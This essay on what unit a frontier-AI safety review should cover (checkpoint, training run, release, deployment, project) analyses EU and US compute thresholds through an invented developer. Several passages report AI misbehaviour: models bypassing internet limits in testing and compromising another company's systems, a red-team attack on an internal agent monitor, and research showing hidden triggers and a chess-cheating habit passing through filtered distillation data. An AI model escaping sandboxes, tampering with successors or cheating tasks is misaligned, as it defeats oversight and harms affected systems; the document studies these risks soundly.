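# Choosing the unit of safety evaluation for frontier AI: training run, checkpoint, release or deployment

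## What can a safety review of frontier AI be a review of?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer, and sometimes a government institute or an independent evaluator, examines it for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks or actions that escape human control. Twelve companies had published policies for this work by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A safety review collects the test results and other evidence and ends in a judgement, such as that the model may go on sale or that work on it has to stop until security improves.

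It is less obvious what the judgement is about. A model changes for months before anyone outside the company sees it, and usually keeps changing afterwards. A company can also use one set of weights in several products, or run several models in one product. Whoever designs a review therefore has to choose a unit that has a beginning and an end and receives one verdict. Risks outside that unit may go unexamined.

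### How a model comes into being

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training adjusts the same weights further, with less computing power and more human labour. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from selected examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Throughout training,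 developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An evaluator can load a checkpoint and test it while training continues.

The fourth stage turns the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The configuration is everything around the weights that shapes behaviour: the tools, the standing instructions (the system prompt), the software harness that lets the model plan and act, the computing power it may use for an answer, the safeguards and the access rights. Deployment follows, inside the company or outside it. Updates come last, often as further fine-tuning, which avoids a second pre-training run.

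In practice the stages overlap. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, a forum post on machine learning, separates several properties that people tend to group together when they contrast training with deployment: whether the weights still change, whether mistakes can do serious harm, whether the model has contact with the outside world, and whether its inputs shift unexpectedly. A model can have some of these properties without the others. A developer can keep fine-tuning a model that customers already use, and staff may rely on a half-trained model for important work, especially during a long run. A later incident supports the post's point that mistakes can do serious harm outside deployment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models bypassed limits on internet access during internal testing in 2026 and compromised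 the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

One reader of the forum post replied that developers should enforce sharp boundaries, with a separate test phase in which the weights are fixed and the model is sealed off. OpenAI has moved some way in that direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, requires a safety review before moving from one to the next, and endorses training frontier models without live internet access.

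"Deployment" has no settled definition. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define development as "designing, training, fine-tuning, and applying safeguards to an AI system" and deployment as "releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks". By that definition, a company deploys a model as soon as its own engineers use it for real work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, likewise separate internal deployment from development, in which a tool exists but does not yet operate. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined "deploy" as "use", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reads as broad enough to cover use inside the company. By contrast, as Kwon and Casper point out, a federal bill of September 2025 allowed enforcement only once a system went to outside users. Two months of internal use could thus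 count as a deployment under one text and permit no enforcement under another. Legal texts also disagree about what counts as one model. It helps to distinguish a *release*, which makes a named model version available outside the developer, from a *deployment*, which puts a model to use in a particular configuration for particular users, inside or outside the developer.

### An invented developer

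Take a fictional company, Tarn. It pre-trains a model with 400 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The model is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the run costs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

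Tarn makes two products from this base model. One post-training run turns it into a general assistant. A separate 90-day RL run turns it into a coding agent, which writes and executes software with little supervision. Tarn's engineers use the agent on the company's own code for two months, and then Tarn releases both products. Next, it makes a small, cheap model by distillation, training this "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher", in this case the assistant. It releases the student too. Some months later, Tarn fine-tunes the assistant again and releases the update.

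### Trigger, object and decision

If Tarn says that it reviews its models "by release", it could mean any of three things. The release may be the *trigger*, the event that prompts a review. It may be the *object*, the thing that evaluators test. Or it may be the subject of the *decision*, the step that the review's result is supposed to justify.

Suppose Tarn's plan to release the coding agent triggers a review. The evaluators receive the checkpoint from day 90 of the RL run, in a variant without refusal training, and run it in their own harness. They find no capability above Tarn's danger threshold, and Tarn concludes that customers may use the agent. A planned release triggered the review and the evaluators tested a checkpoint, but Tarn's conclusion is about deployments, in which customers connect the agent to their own files and servers. To reach that conclusion, Tarn must also assume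 that the weights it ships behave like the weights the evaluators tested, and that the evaluators' harness drew out as much capability as a customer's harness will.

This arrangement resembles common practice. Charnock and colleagues report that most third-party evaluations have tested checkpoints through an API, including pre-release versions, variants with refusals removed and models the developer kept internal. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly argues that most safety tests examine the model alone, without the interface and users of a real product, so scores often fail to predict how a deployment will behave.

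A safety evaluation can also inform a decision about how to continue developing a model, with no release in question. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evaluations of Astra, then an unreleased model, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety policy. It paused activities with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as two reasons to strengthen safeguards across all stages of training.

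OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires a model at the "High" threshold to have adequate safeguards against severe harm before deployment. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the requirement also applies during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model. One test on one checkpoint can therefore determine whether the model may be released or whether work on it may continue, depending on the score. Other companies also distinguish deployment from development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

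A safety review can also examine something other than a model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues, who describe the exercise, list four ways to time such assessments: at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. None of these requires a new model, since the events can be of other kinds.

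The trigger, object and decision in a safety review need not match. Evaluators have good reasons to test weights without safeguards, since a thief who steals the weights gets them without the company's filters. A mismatch becomes a problem when nobody justifies using results from the object tested to support the decision.

### What the tests measure

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes a model's *capabilities*, what it can do, from its *propensities*, what it tends to do by default. Tarn's agent may be able to write malicious code but rarely do so unless asked. Many familiar measures mix the two. For example, a model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest, or it may only have learned more facts.

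Capability tests depend on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to bring out everything the model can do. They try better prompts, add tools, take the best of many attempts or fine-tune the model for the task. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Grey and Segerie stress that failing a test does not prove that a model lacks a capability, although passing proves that it has it. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore means partly that the evaluators did not get it to do so, and it applies to the configuration they tried.

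Which version to test depends on the purpose of the test. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of test by purpose. Developers use a maximal capability evaluation to find the upper limit of a harmful capability and work out which protections they need. They usually run it after instruction fine-tuning (training to follow requests) and before adding guardrails. A safeguard evaluation tests the model with its protections in place and helps developers decide whether to deploy it. The Forum recommends repeating this evaluation when the developer fine-tunes further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Tarn would therefore test two versions of the agent for a single release, and would need to repeat the safeguard evaluation after adding a tool, even if the weights stayed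 the same.

A *safety case* is one way to connect such results to a decision. Buhl and colleagues define it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The more recent *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition and also ties the argument to a context. Buhl and colleagues name four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the safety case holds. Their running example is deployment, but they say a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run.

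The scope of a safety case matters most for the choice of unit. It has to specify the system and its intended use, and list which changes the argument covers and which require a new one. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training on the order of 10% of the pre-training compute. For Tarn's base model, 10% is 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Once the changes exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. Unlike a test score alone, a safety case therefore states the limits within which it applies. Buhl and colleagues concede, however, that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics in older industries accuse them of producing false assurance.

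### Seven candidate units

The table runs roughly from narrow to wide and counts the reviews that each unit would produce if Tarn gave every instance one review.

| Unit | What it takes in | Reviews for Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training | 5 if Tarn tests the last checkpoint of each run; 7 if it also tests the agent on days 30 and 60 |
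| Training run | One stretch of training, with its data, method and computing power | 5, or 1 if only pre-training counts |
| Release | One named model version that becomes available outside the developer | 4 |
| Deployment | One model at work in one configuration, for particular users, inside or outside the developer | At least 5 |
| Development project | The runs, experiments, data generation and helper models behind one or more releases | 1 to 4 |
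| Product line | A family of releases that share a base model, a name or a lineage | 1, or 2 if Tarn sells the agent under a separate name |
| Developer | All of a company's models, its own use of them and the practices that govern both | 1 per reporting period |

The five runs are pre-training, the assistant's post-training, the agent's RL run, the distillation and the later fine-tuning. The four releases are the assistant, the agent, the small model and the updated assistant. There are five deployments, because the agent's internal use counts separately, and six if Tarn offers the agent both in a sealed environment and with access to customers' servers. The number of projects depends on whether Tarn treats everything that descends from the base model as one effort or opens a new project for each release. If the unit is the developer, the number of reviews depends on how often they are scheduled,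 regardless of what Tarn trains or releases.

One review of a project could include more testing than five reviews of runs, so more reviews do not mean a stricter regime. The units differ more in which problems a review can find and when. If release triggers the review, Tarn may not review the coding agent until its engineers have used it for two months. A test of the day-90 checkpoint would come earlier but would not cover the permissions that the agent will have on Tarn's own machines. A review of the internal deployment would cover those permissions, but Tarn would have to repeat much of the work on the underlying weights for the public release.

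The rows also overlap more than the table shows. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems can change continuously, without natural checkpoints, because no customers are waiting for stable versions. Such a system may also call on other AI systems, modify code those systems depend on or launch training runs, which makes it hard to say where the system ends. If Tarn's engineers let the agent write training code for the updated assistant, the agent is both a deployment and a helper model in the project that produces the update.

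## Where does one model end and the next begin?

Tarn's four releases all come from one pre-training run, three through the same weights and the small student through the assistant's outputs. A regulator who asks for a risk assessment of "each model" has to know whether Tarn has made one model, two or four. The answer has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act requires a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the market (the "provider") to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is also classed as having "systemic risk", the provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn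 a model into a new one, but the Act contains no test for when that has happened.

### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "model" broadly, because developers work iteratively and techniques such as distillation, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) and merging (combining the weights of several models) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs before it do not count. Anything the provider does to the model after the large run, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, both before and after the model goes on the market.

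Under this rule, Tarn's base model, assistant, coding agent and updated assistant are one model, but Tarn still has to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout its lifecycle. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Tarn also has to keep the technical documentation up to date throughout.

The Commission had first proposed a much narrower unit. Under its April 2025 consultation draft, a provider's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for a general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives this as 3 × 10²¹ FLOP under the threshold then proposed. Tarn's model uses 2.4 × 10¹² operations per training token, so it would have reached that limit after about 1.25 billion tokens of post-training,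 less than a ten-thousandth of the pre-training data. Nearly every serious round of post-training would have produced a new model. Under the final text, the provider's own later work never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

Under the final rule, providers do not have to produce a new set of documents for every fine-tuning run, and they cannot discard a model's history by renaming it. But shared ancestry is poor evidence that two systems behave alike. The rule counts Tarn's chat assistant and an agent that executes software as one model, although evaluators may learn little about the second by testing the first.

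### Another rule for outsiders

Suppose a security firm licenses Tarn's weights and trains them further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm is now a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of a modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this by compute rather than lineage, and its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

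A third of Tarn's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The security firm could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP on its modification, which is the Act's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider. If the firm does not know Tarn's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the Act's threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. So a firm that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning becomes a provider if Tarn keeps its figure secret but not if Tarn publishes it, even though the resulting weights are the same.

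The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be stricter on people who modify large models. It expects few modifiers to reach the threshold for now and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as deliberately high, leaving most fine-tuning free of provider obligations. A modifier who reaches the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

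The two rules make better sense as rules about responsibility than as tests of whether the weights have become a different model. As tests they look inconsistent, because Tarn could double its total compute with more training and still have the old model, while an outsider who did a third as much would have a new one. Tarn must already continuously assess whatever it does to the model, so nothing is lost by treating its later work as a continuation. But it cannot reasonably foresee what an outsider will do with that much compute, which is the European Commission's own argument for shifting the duty to the outsider. In less clear cases, such as when a customer fine-tunes a model through Tarn's interface and never holds the weights, the Commission would decide case by case who the modifier is, with control over the weights as an important factor.

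The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are also not meant to be permanent. In May 2026 the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still carried the version of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update from that summer, dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026. This is probably a slip for 2025, since the day and month match the original, though a reissue that summer remains possible. The numerical thresholds may change before the concepts do. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)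 reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, and the Commission can change that threshold without new legislation.

### What counts as training compute

Both rules depend on a training compute figure that the developer calculates itself. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's weights. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is a broader cumulative total, which should generally include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

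Pre-training and fine-tuning therefore count. So does the compute a developer spends generating synthetic training data (text a model writes for itself or another model to learn from), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten and discards the rest, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find those ten. When a developer merges several sets of weights, or starts a new model from old ones, the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

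The exclusions are more surprising. A developer may leave out:

- exploratory research that improves the model only through what the staff learned from it, and failed experiments in generating data;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), since they diagnose a model without improving it;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
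- the training of the parent model in a distillation;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public text.

Some of these distinctions will be hard to apply in practice. A batch of synthetic data does not count if the developer rejects it as a failed experiment, but the whole batch counts if one sample in ten survives. The reinforcement learning behind Tarn's agent raises a similar problem. The agent attempts a programming task many times, and the successful attempts shape its weights. The example of the 100 samples and the general rule both suggest that the failed attempts should count too, but the annex does not mention them explicitly.

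For the total itself, the Commission accepts any method that the provider believes accurate to within 30%. One is the formula used earlier for Tarn's base run. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it reaches in practice. At the peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation used in one of the Commission's examples, Tarn's base run would take 10,000 chips about 84 days. The hardware method suits reinforcement learning better because the developer doesn't have to count the tokens used in each failed attempt.

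Tarn's base model is estimated at 3.6 × 10²⁵, and even if the true figure were 30% lower, it would still be far above 10²⁵. There should be no dispute about which side of that line it falls on, but the small model is harder to classify.

### Is the student a new model?

Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which the assistant wrote 2 trillion and the rest came from elsewhere. The student's own training costs

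6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Writing text is cheaper per token than learning from it. It takes about two operations per parameter, because the model only runs forwards and has no weights to correct. But the assistant is twenty times the student's size, so its share comes to

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is 2.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. It excludes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ that Tarn used to train the teacher's base model, because the annex exempts the training of distillation parents.

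This total depends heavily on how much generated text Tarn discards and whether it publishes what it keeps. If the assistant writes 12 trillion tokens and Tarn keeps the best 2 trillion, generation adds 9.6 × 10²⁴ and brings the student's total to 1.08 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If Tarn instead publishes the 2 trillion tokens, the compute used to generate them no longer counts and the total falls to 1.2 × 10²⁴. The student could have about the same abilities in all three cases.

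The sum matters only if the student is a separate model, and the guidelines can be read either way. On one reading, the student is a continuation of the teacher. The European Commission lists distillation first among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and it deals with this by interpreting "model" broadly. Tarn itself trains the student, downstream of its large pre-training run. If that makes the student part of the teacher's lifecycle, the student belongs to a model that passed 10²⁵ FLOP long ago, and Tarn's duty to assess systemic risk covers the student too.

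On the other reading, the student has its own lifecycle because it had its own large pre-training run. It started from fresh weights and learned from 10 trillion tokens, most of which did not involve the teacher. That fits the Commission's definition of a foundational run better than it fits fine-tuning. The student's training compute is then 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Tarn has the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model, which begin at about 10²³, but not those for systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the student individually as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact warranted it.

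The annex does not settle the matter. It exempts the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so its drafters evidently had both situations in mind. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, leans towards counting the parent's compute. It says that distilled and quantised versions of a model above 10²³ FLOP must take the original's compute into account, so a small variant of a general-purpose model remains general-purpose. Tarn's student exceeds 10²³ FLOP even without the parent's compute. But if the same principle applied at 10²⁵ FLOP, the student would count as a systemic-risk model, and the exemption for distillation parents would have little effect.

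A student like Tarn's, which has new weights and mostly new data, seems better treated as a separate model. A quantised copy is clearly the same model as its original, because its weights are the same numbers after rounding. Either treatment has a drawback as a general policy. If students always count as separate models, a developer can transfer much of a dangerous capability to one that falls below every threshold. If they always count as part of the teacher, even a tiny model that can barely summarise an email is subject to the full evaluation regime.

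### Frontier models in American law

American lawmakers have mostly set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, but they differ on how to treat later training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces the earlier attempts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, described "dual-use foundation models" by the dangers they posed and used 10²⁶ as an interim test for its reporting duties. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at first covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. After industry objected, legislators dropped the performance clause and added a floor of $100 million in training costs.

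The performance clause would have extended the law to smaller training runs as better algorithms let them produce stronger models. The other amendment, the cost floor, would have narrowed the law's coverage as computing became cheaper, since a run of 10²⁶ operations will at some point cost less than $100 million.

Under the final SB 1047, a developer who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would also have created another covered model. This compute threshold was 30% of the main one, close to the EU's one third, but it was a fixed amount and applied no matter who did the fine-tuning.

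California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a simpler test. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies. The act treats duties for substantially modified versions separately. Tarn's base model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is not a frontier model in California, but it would become one if Tarn used more than 6.4 × 10²⁵ further operations to train the same weights. The act is less clear about models modified by a different firm. On one reading, a firm that briefly fine-tunes another developer's model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations has its own frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. The same fine-tuning would fall below the EU's one-third threshold.

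The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The state has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the 2025 wording is more useful as an example of how to treat distillation than as a guide to current law. It would have covered some student models that the EU's method of counting compute leaves out, but only large ones. Tarn's student would not have been covered, because its teacher was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even with a teacher above that threshold, the student would have been covered only if each chip-hour cost more than about three dollars, since its 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations would take roughly 1.6 million chip-hours at the speeds assumed above.

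| Definition | Threshold in operations | Other conditions | Later training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | The provider can contest the presumption; the Commission can designate models below the line | The provider's own training adds to the total; an outsider becomes a provider above one third |
| Executive Order 14110, interim test | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | No separate rule |
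| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Cost above $100 million | Creates another covered model from 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None for the model itself | Adds to the total |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Cost above $100 million; lower cost line for distilled models | No separate rule for fine-tuning |

### How good a marker is compute?

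All of these definitions depend on compute, mainly for practical reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that training compute is a single quantity that developers can measure and regulators can verify, and that both can estimate it before training starts. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Under EU law, Tarn has to estimate its total before the large run begins and, if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, notify the Commission within two weeks. Compute also tracks capability reasonably well across models of the same period, because it rises with both model size and the amount of training data. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

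The standard criticism is that the rule uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Developers may also deliberately stop training just below the threshold. The threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because runs below it produce capabilities that once required runs above it.

When pre-training used nearly all of the compute, a larger total generally meant a more capable model. Reinforcement learning makes the total a less reliable guide to capability. Suppose Tarn's 90-day run uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations and turns a model that answered questions into one that can work through a long programming task alone. The total rises by only 8%, from 3.6 to 3.9 × 10²⁵, which gives little indication of how much the model has changed.

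A count of training compute leaves out inference-time reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. If the assistant spends 100,000 tokens on a problem when it used to spend 1,000, each answer costs a hundred times as much and may be considerably better, but its training compute has not changed. The effect is greatest for small models. A user can buy 20,000 tokens from the student for the price of 1,000 from the 400-billion-parameter assistant. On problems where longer thinking helps, a model below the threshold could match the quick answers of a model above it.

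Defenders of compute thresholds have a good answer to part of this objection. The threshold selects which developers must measure danger, rather than measuring it, so the compute count need not rank models finely as long as the most dangerous ones end up above the threshold. Reinforcement learning is included in the count, explicitly in SB 53 and under the general rule in the EU, so heavy use of it brings a model to the threshold sooner. The EU's method also counts some inference, including every token a teacher model generates when it reasons at length to produce private training data for a student model. The reasoning a model does for its users is not counted, but one can argue that it belongs in a review of the deployment anyway, since the customer's settings determine how much of it takes place.

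The answer is weaker for models like the student, which use little training compute of their own but may be dangerous because of the capabilities they inherited and the compute they use at inference. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, along with many harmless models. The alternative is a capability clause like the one in the first version of SB 1047, or the EU's power to designate a model regardless of its compute. Such a clause follows the risk more closely, but a model must be tested to determine whether the law requires testing it. The clause therefore works best as a supplement to the threshold, for models that a regulator already has reason to suspect are dangerous.

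Compute is an even less convincing test of whether a modified model is a new one. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals, while a long one can teach it a language that is irrelevant to any risk assessment. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a report in a series of external studies on the AI Act, considers measuring the change directly. An evaluator gives both versions the same tests and compares either their capability profiles (the pattern of scores across different abilities) or their answers to each item. The choice matters because two versions can both score 80% while failing different questions. The report treats compute and the amount of fine-tuning data as proxies for this kind of change. Direct comparison requires someone to choose the questions and decide how much difference makes a model new. The tests also have to run after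 the modification, when the developer has already paid for it.

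## What counts as one development project?

Lineage shows which weights a release descends from, but much of the work behind a release happens outside that line of descent. Suppose Tarn is preparing its updated assistant. At least five kinds of work feed into it:

- *Pilot experiments.* Before the large pre-training run, Tarn trained several dozen small models to choose its data and settings. It kept none of them, but their results decided what the large run would learn from.
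- *Teacher and reward models.* Besides any teacher, the update needed a reward model to score its answers during RL. Tarn built this reward model from an older model with a pre-training run of its own.
- *Synthetic data.* The first assistant wrote part of the text that the update trains on.
- *Abandoned branches.* Tarn once began an RL run on the base model to make a tool that finds security holes. It stopped on day 40, when tests showed that the tool could also exploit them. Engineers kept 50,000 of its worked solutions, deleted everything about attacks and put the remainder into the update's training data.
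- *Earlier models as workers.* The coding agent wrote much of the update's training code.

The European Commission excludes pilot runs and reward model training from its compute count, so both can shape a model without counting toward a legal threshold. Company practice offers little more help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found limited guidance on drawing boundaries around modular AI systems and no standard way to list their dependencies. It also warns of blind spots where the components meet.

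### Five ways to draw the boundary

A regulator could first define a project by its *shared pre-training run*, the test the Commission uses to decide what belongs to one model. This boundary is easy to check because a developer's records show which weights started from which. It puts the coding agent and the abandoned security branch in the same project as the update. It leaves out the reward model, although that model's scores guided the update's RL training. It also leaves out the small student model, if a distilled model with its own large training run counts as new.

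Under a *shared purpose* rule, everything Tarn made to sell a general assistant counts as one project: the base model, the first assistant, the reward model and arguably the student, which is a cheaper assistant. The coding agent and the security branch are excluded. This rule fits how companies plan, but the developer states the purpose and can restate it. If Tarn describes its goal as "software for office work", the project also includes the coding agent.

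*Team and budget* are recorded in documents, and they identify the people who can answer for a decision. But suppose one group at Tarn makes the assistant, its reward model and the update, a second makes the agent and the security branch, a third makes the student, and the research division pays for pre-training. The update's project then excludes the base model, from which the update gets nearly all its abilities. A reorganisation could also move the project's boundary without any change to the models' weights.

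*Causal contribution to the weights* is the criterion closest to what an evaluator wants to know. It includes the reward model and the security branch's solutions. But it has no clear limit, because the pilot runs also influenced the weights, and so did every paper that Tarn's researchers read. A workable rule might count only what supplied starting weights, training data or reward scores. That would exclude the coding agent, even though a model that writes training code has an unusual opportunity to tamper with its successor.

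The last candidate, *ability to stand alone*, comes from American environmental law. Two pieces of work are separate if Tarn would have carried out each without the other. The update could not exist without the base model and the first assistant, and the reward model has no use apart from the update. The agent has its own customers, and Tarn's engineers could have written the training code themselves. The security branch began for its own reasons, and other examples could have replaced its solutions. The weakness is that Tarn, which knows best what it would have done otherwise, has an interest in the answer.

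| Belongs to the update's project? | Shared pre-training run | Shared purpose | Team and budget | Causal contribution | Cannot stand alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| First assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | No | No | Only if writing code counts | No |
| Security branch | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reward model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
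| Small student | No | Yes | No | No | No |

No two columns match, and only the first assistant belongs to the project under every rule. The security branch matters most for safety. Tarn stopped it before release because it was dangerous, and three of the five rules would exclude it from the update's review. Excluding it would be a mistake if anything dangerous could have survived in the 50,000 filtered solutions.

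### Can a trait pass through harmless-looking data?

Distillation is meant to transfer abilities from one model to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026, that it can also transfer traits through unrelated data. They prompted or fine-tuned a teacher model to have a trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers, and then had it generate unrelated number sequences, code or written-out reasoning. They filtered out every reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. A control student was trained on material from a model without the trait. When asked neutral questions, the first student often showed the teacher's trait.

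Other groups have since reproduced the effect, with exceptions. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained each student on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favoured a particular animal, actor or politician. In the most striking case, a control version of the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. But students named some animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. In one test, a simple statistical classifier could barely tell the teacher's sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 where 0.50 is chance, so an inspector who read the data would probably have passed it.

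A favourite politician is a long way from a dangerous skill. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, therefore tried traits that resemble the ones safety researchers fear:

- *A skill.* They trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% in a variant of the training method. A control student did not improve.
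- *A hidden trigger.* The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only number sequences did the same on 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's.
- *A habit of cheating.* The teacher played chess against a program that it could beat only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, against 11% for the untouched model and at most 7% for control students.

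In every case the student performed worse than its teacher. In the chess experiment, and when learning the harder skill of imitating a random neural network, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than finished text. When they trained on text alone, the harder skill did not transfer. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, but do not estimate how often it would.

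Where to draw the boundary depends partly on how far the effect spreads beyond one family of weights. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. They also showed mathematically that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. If that explains the effect, a boundary around the shared pre-training run would contain the problem.

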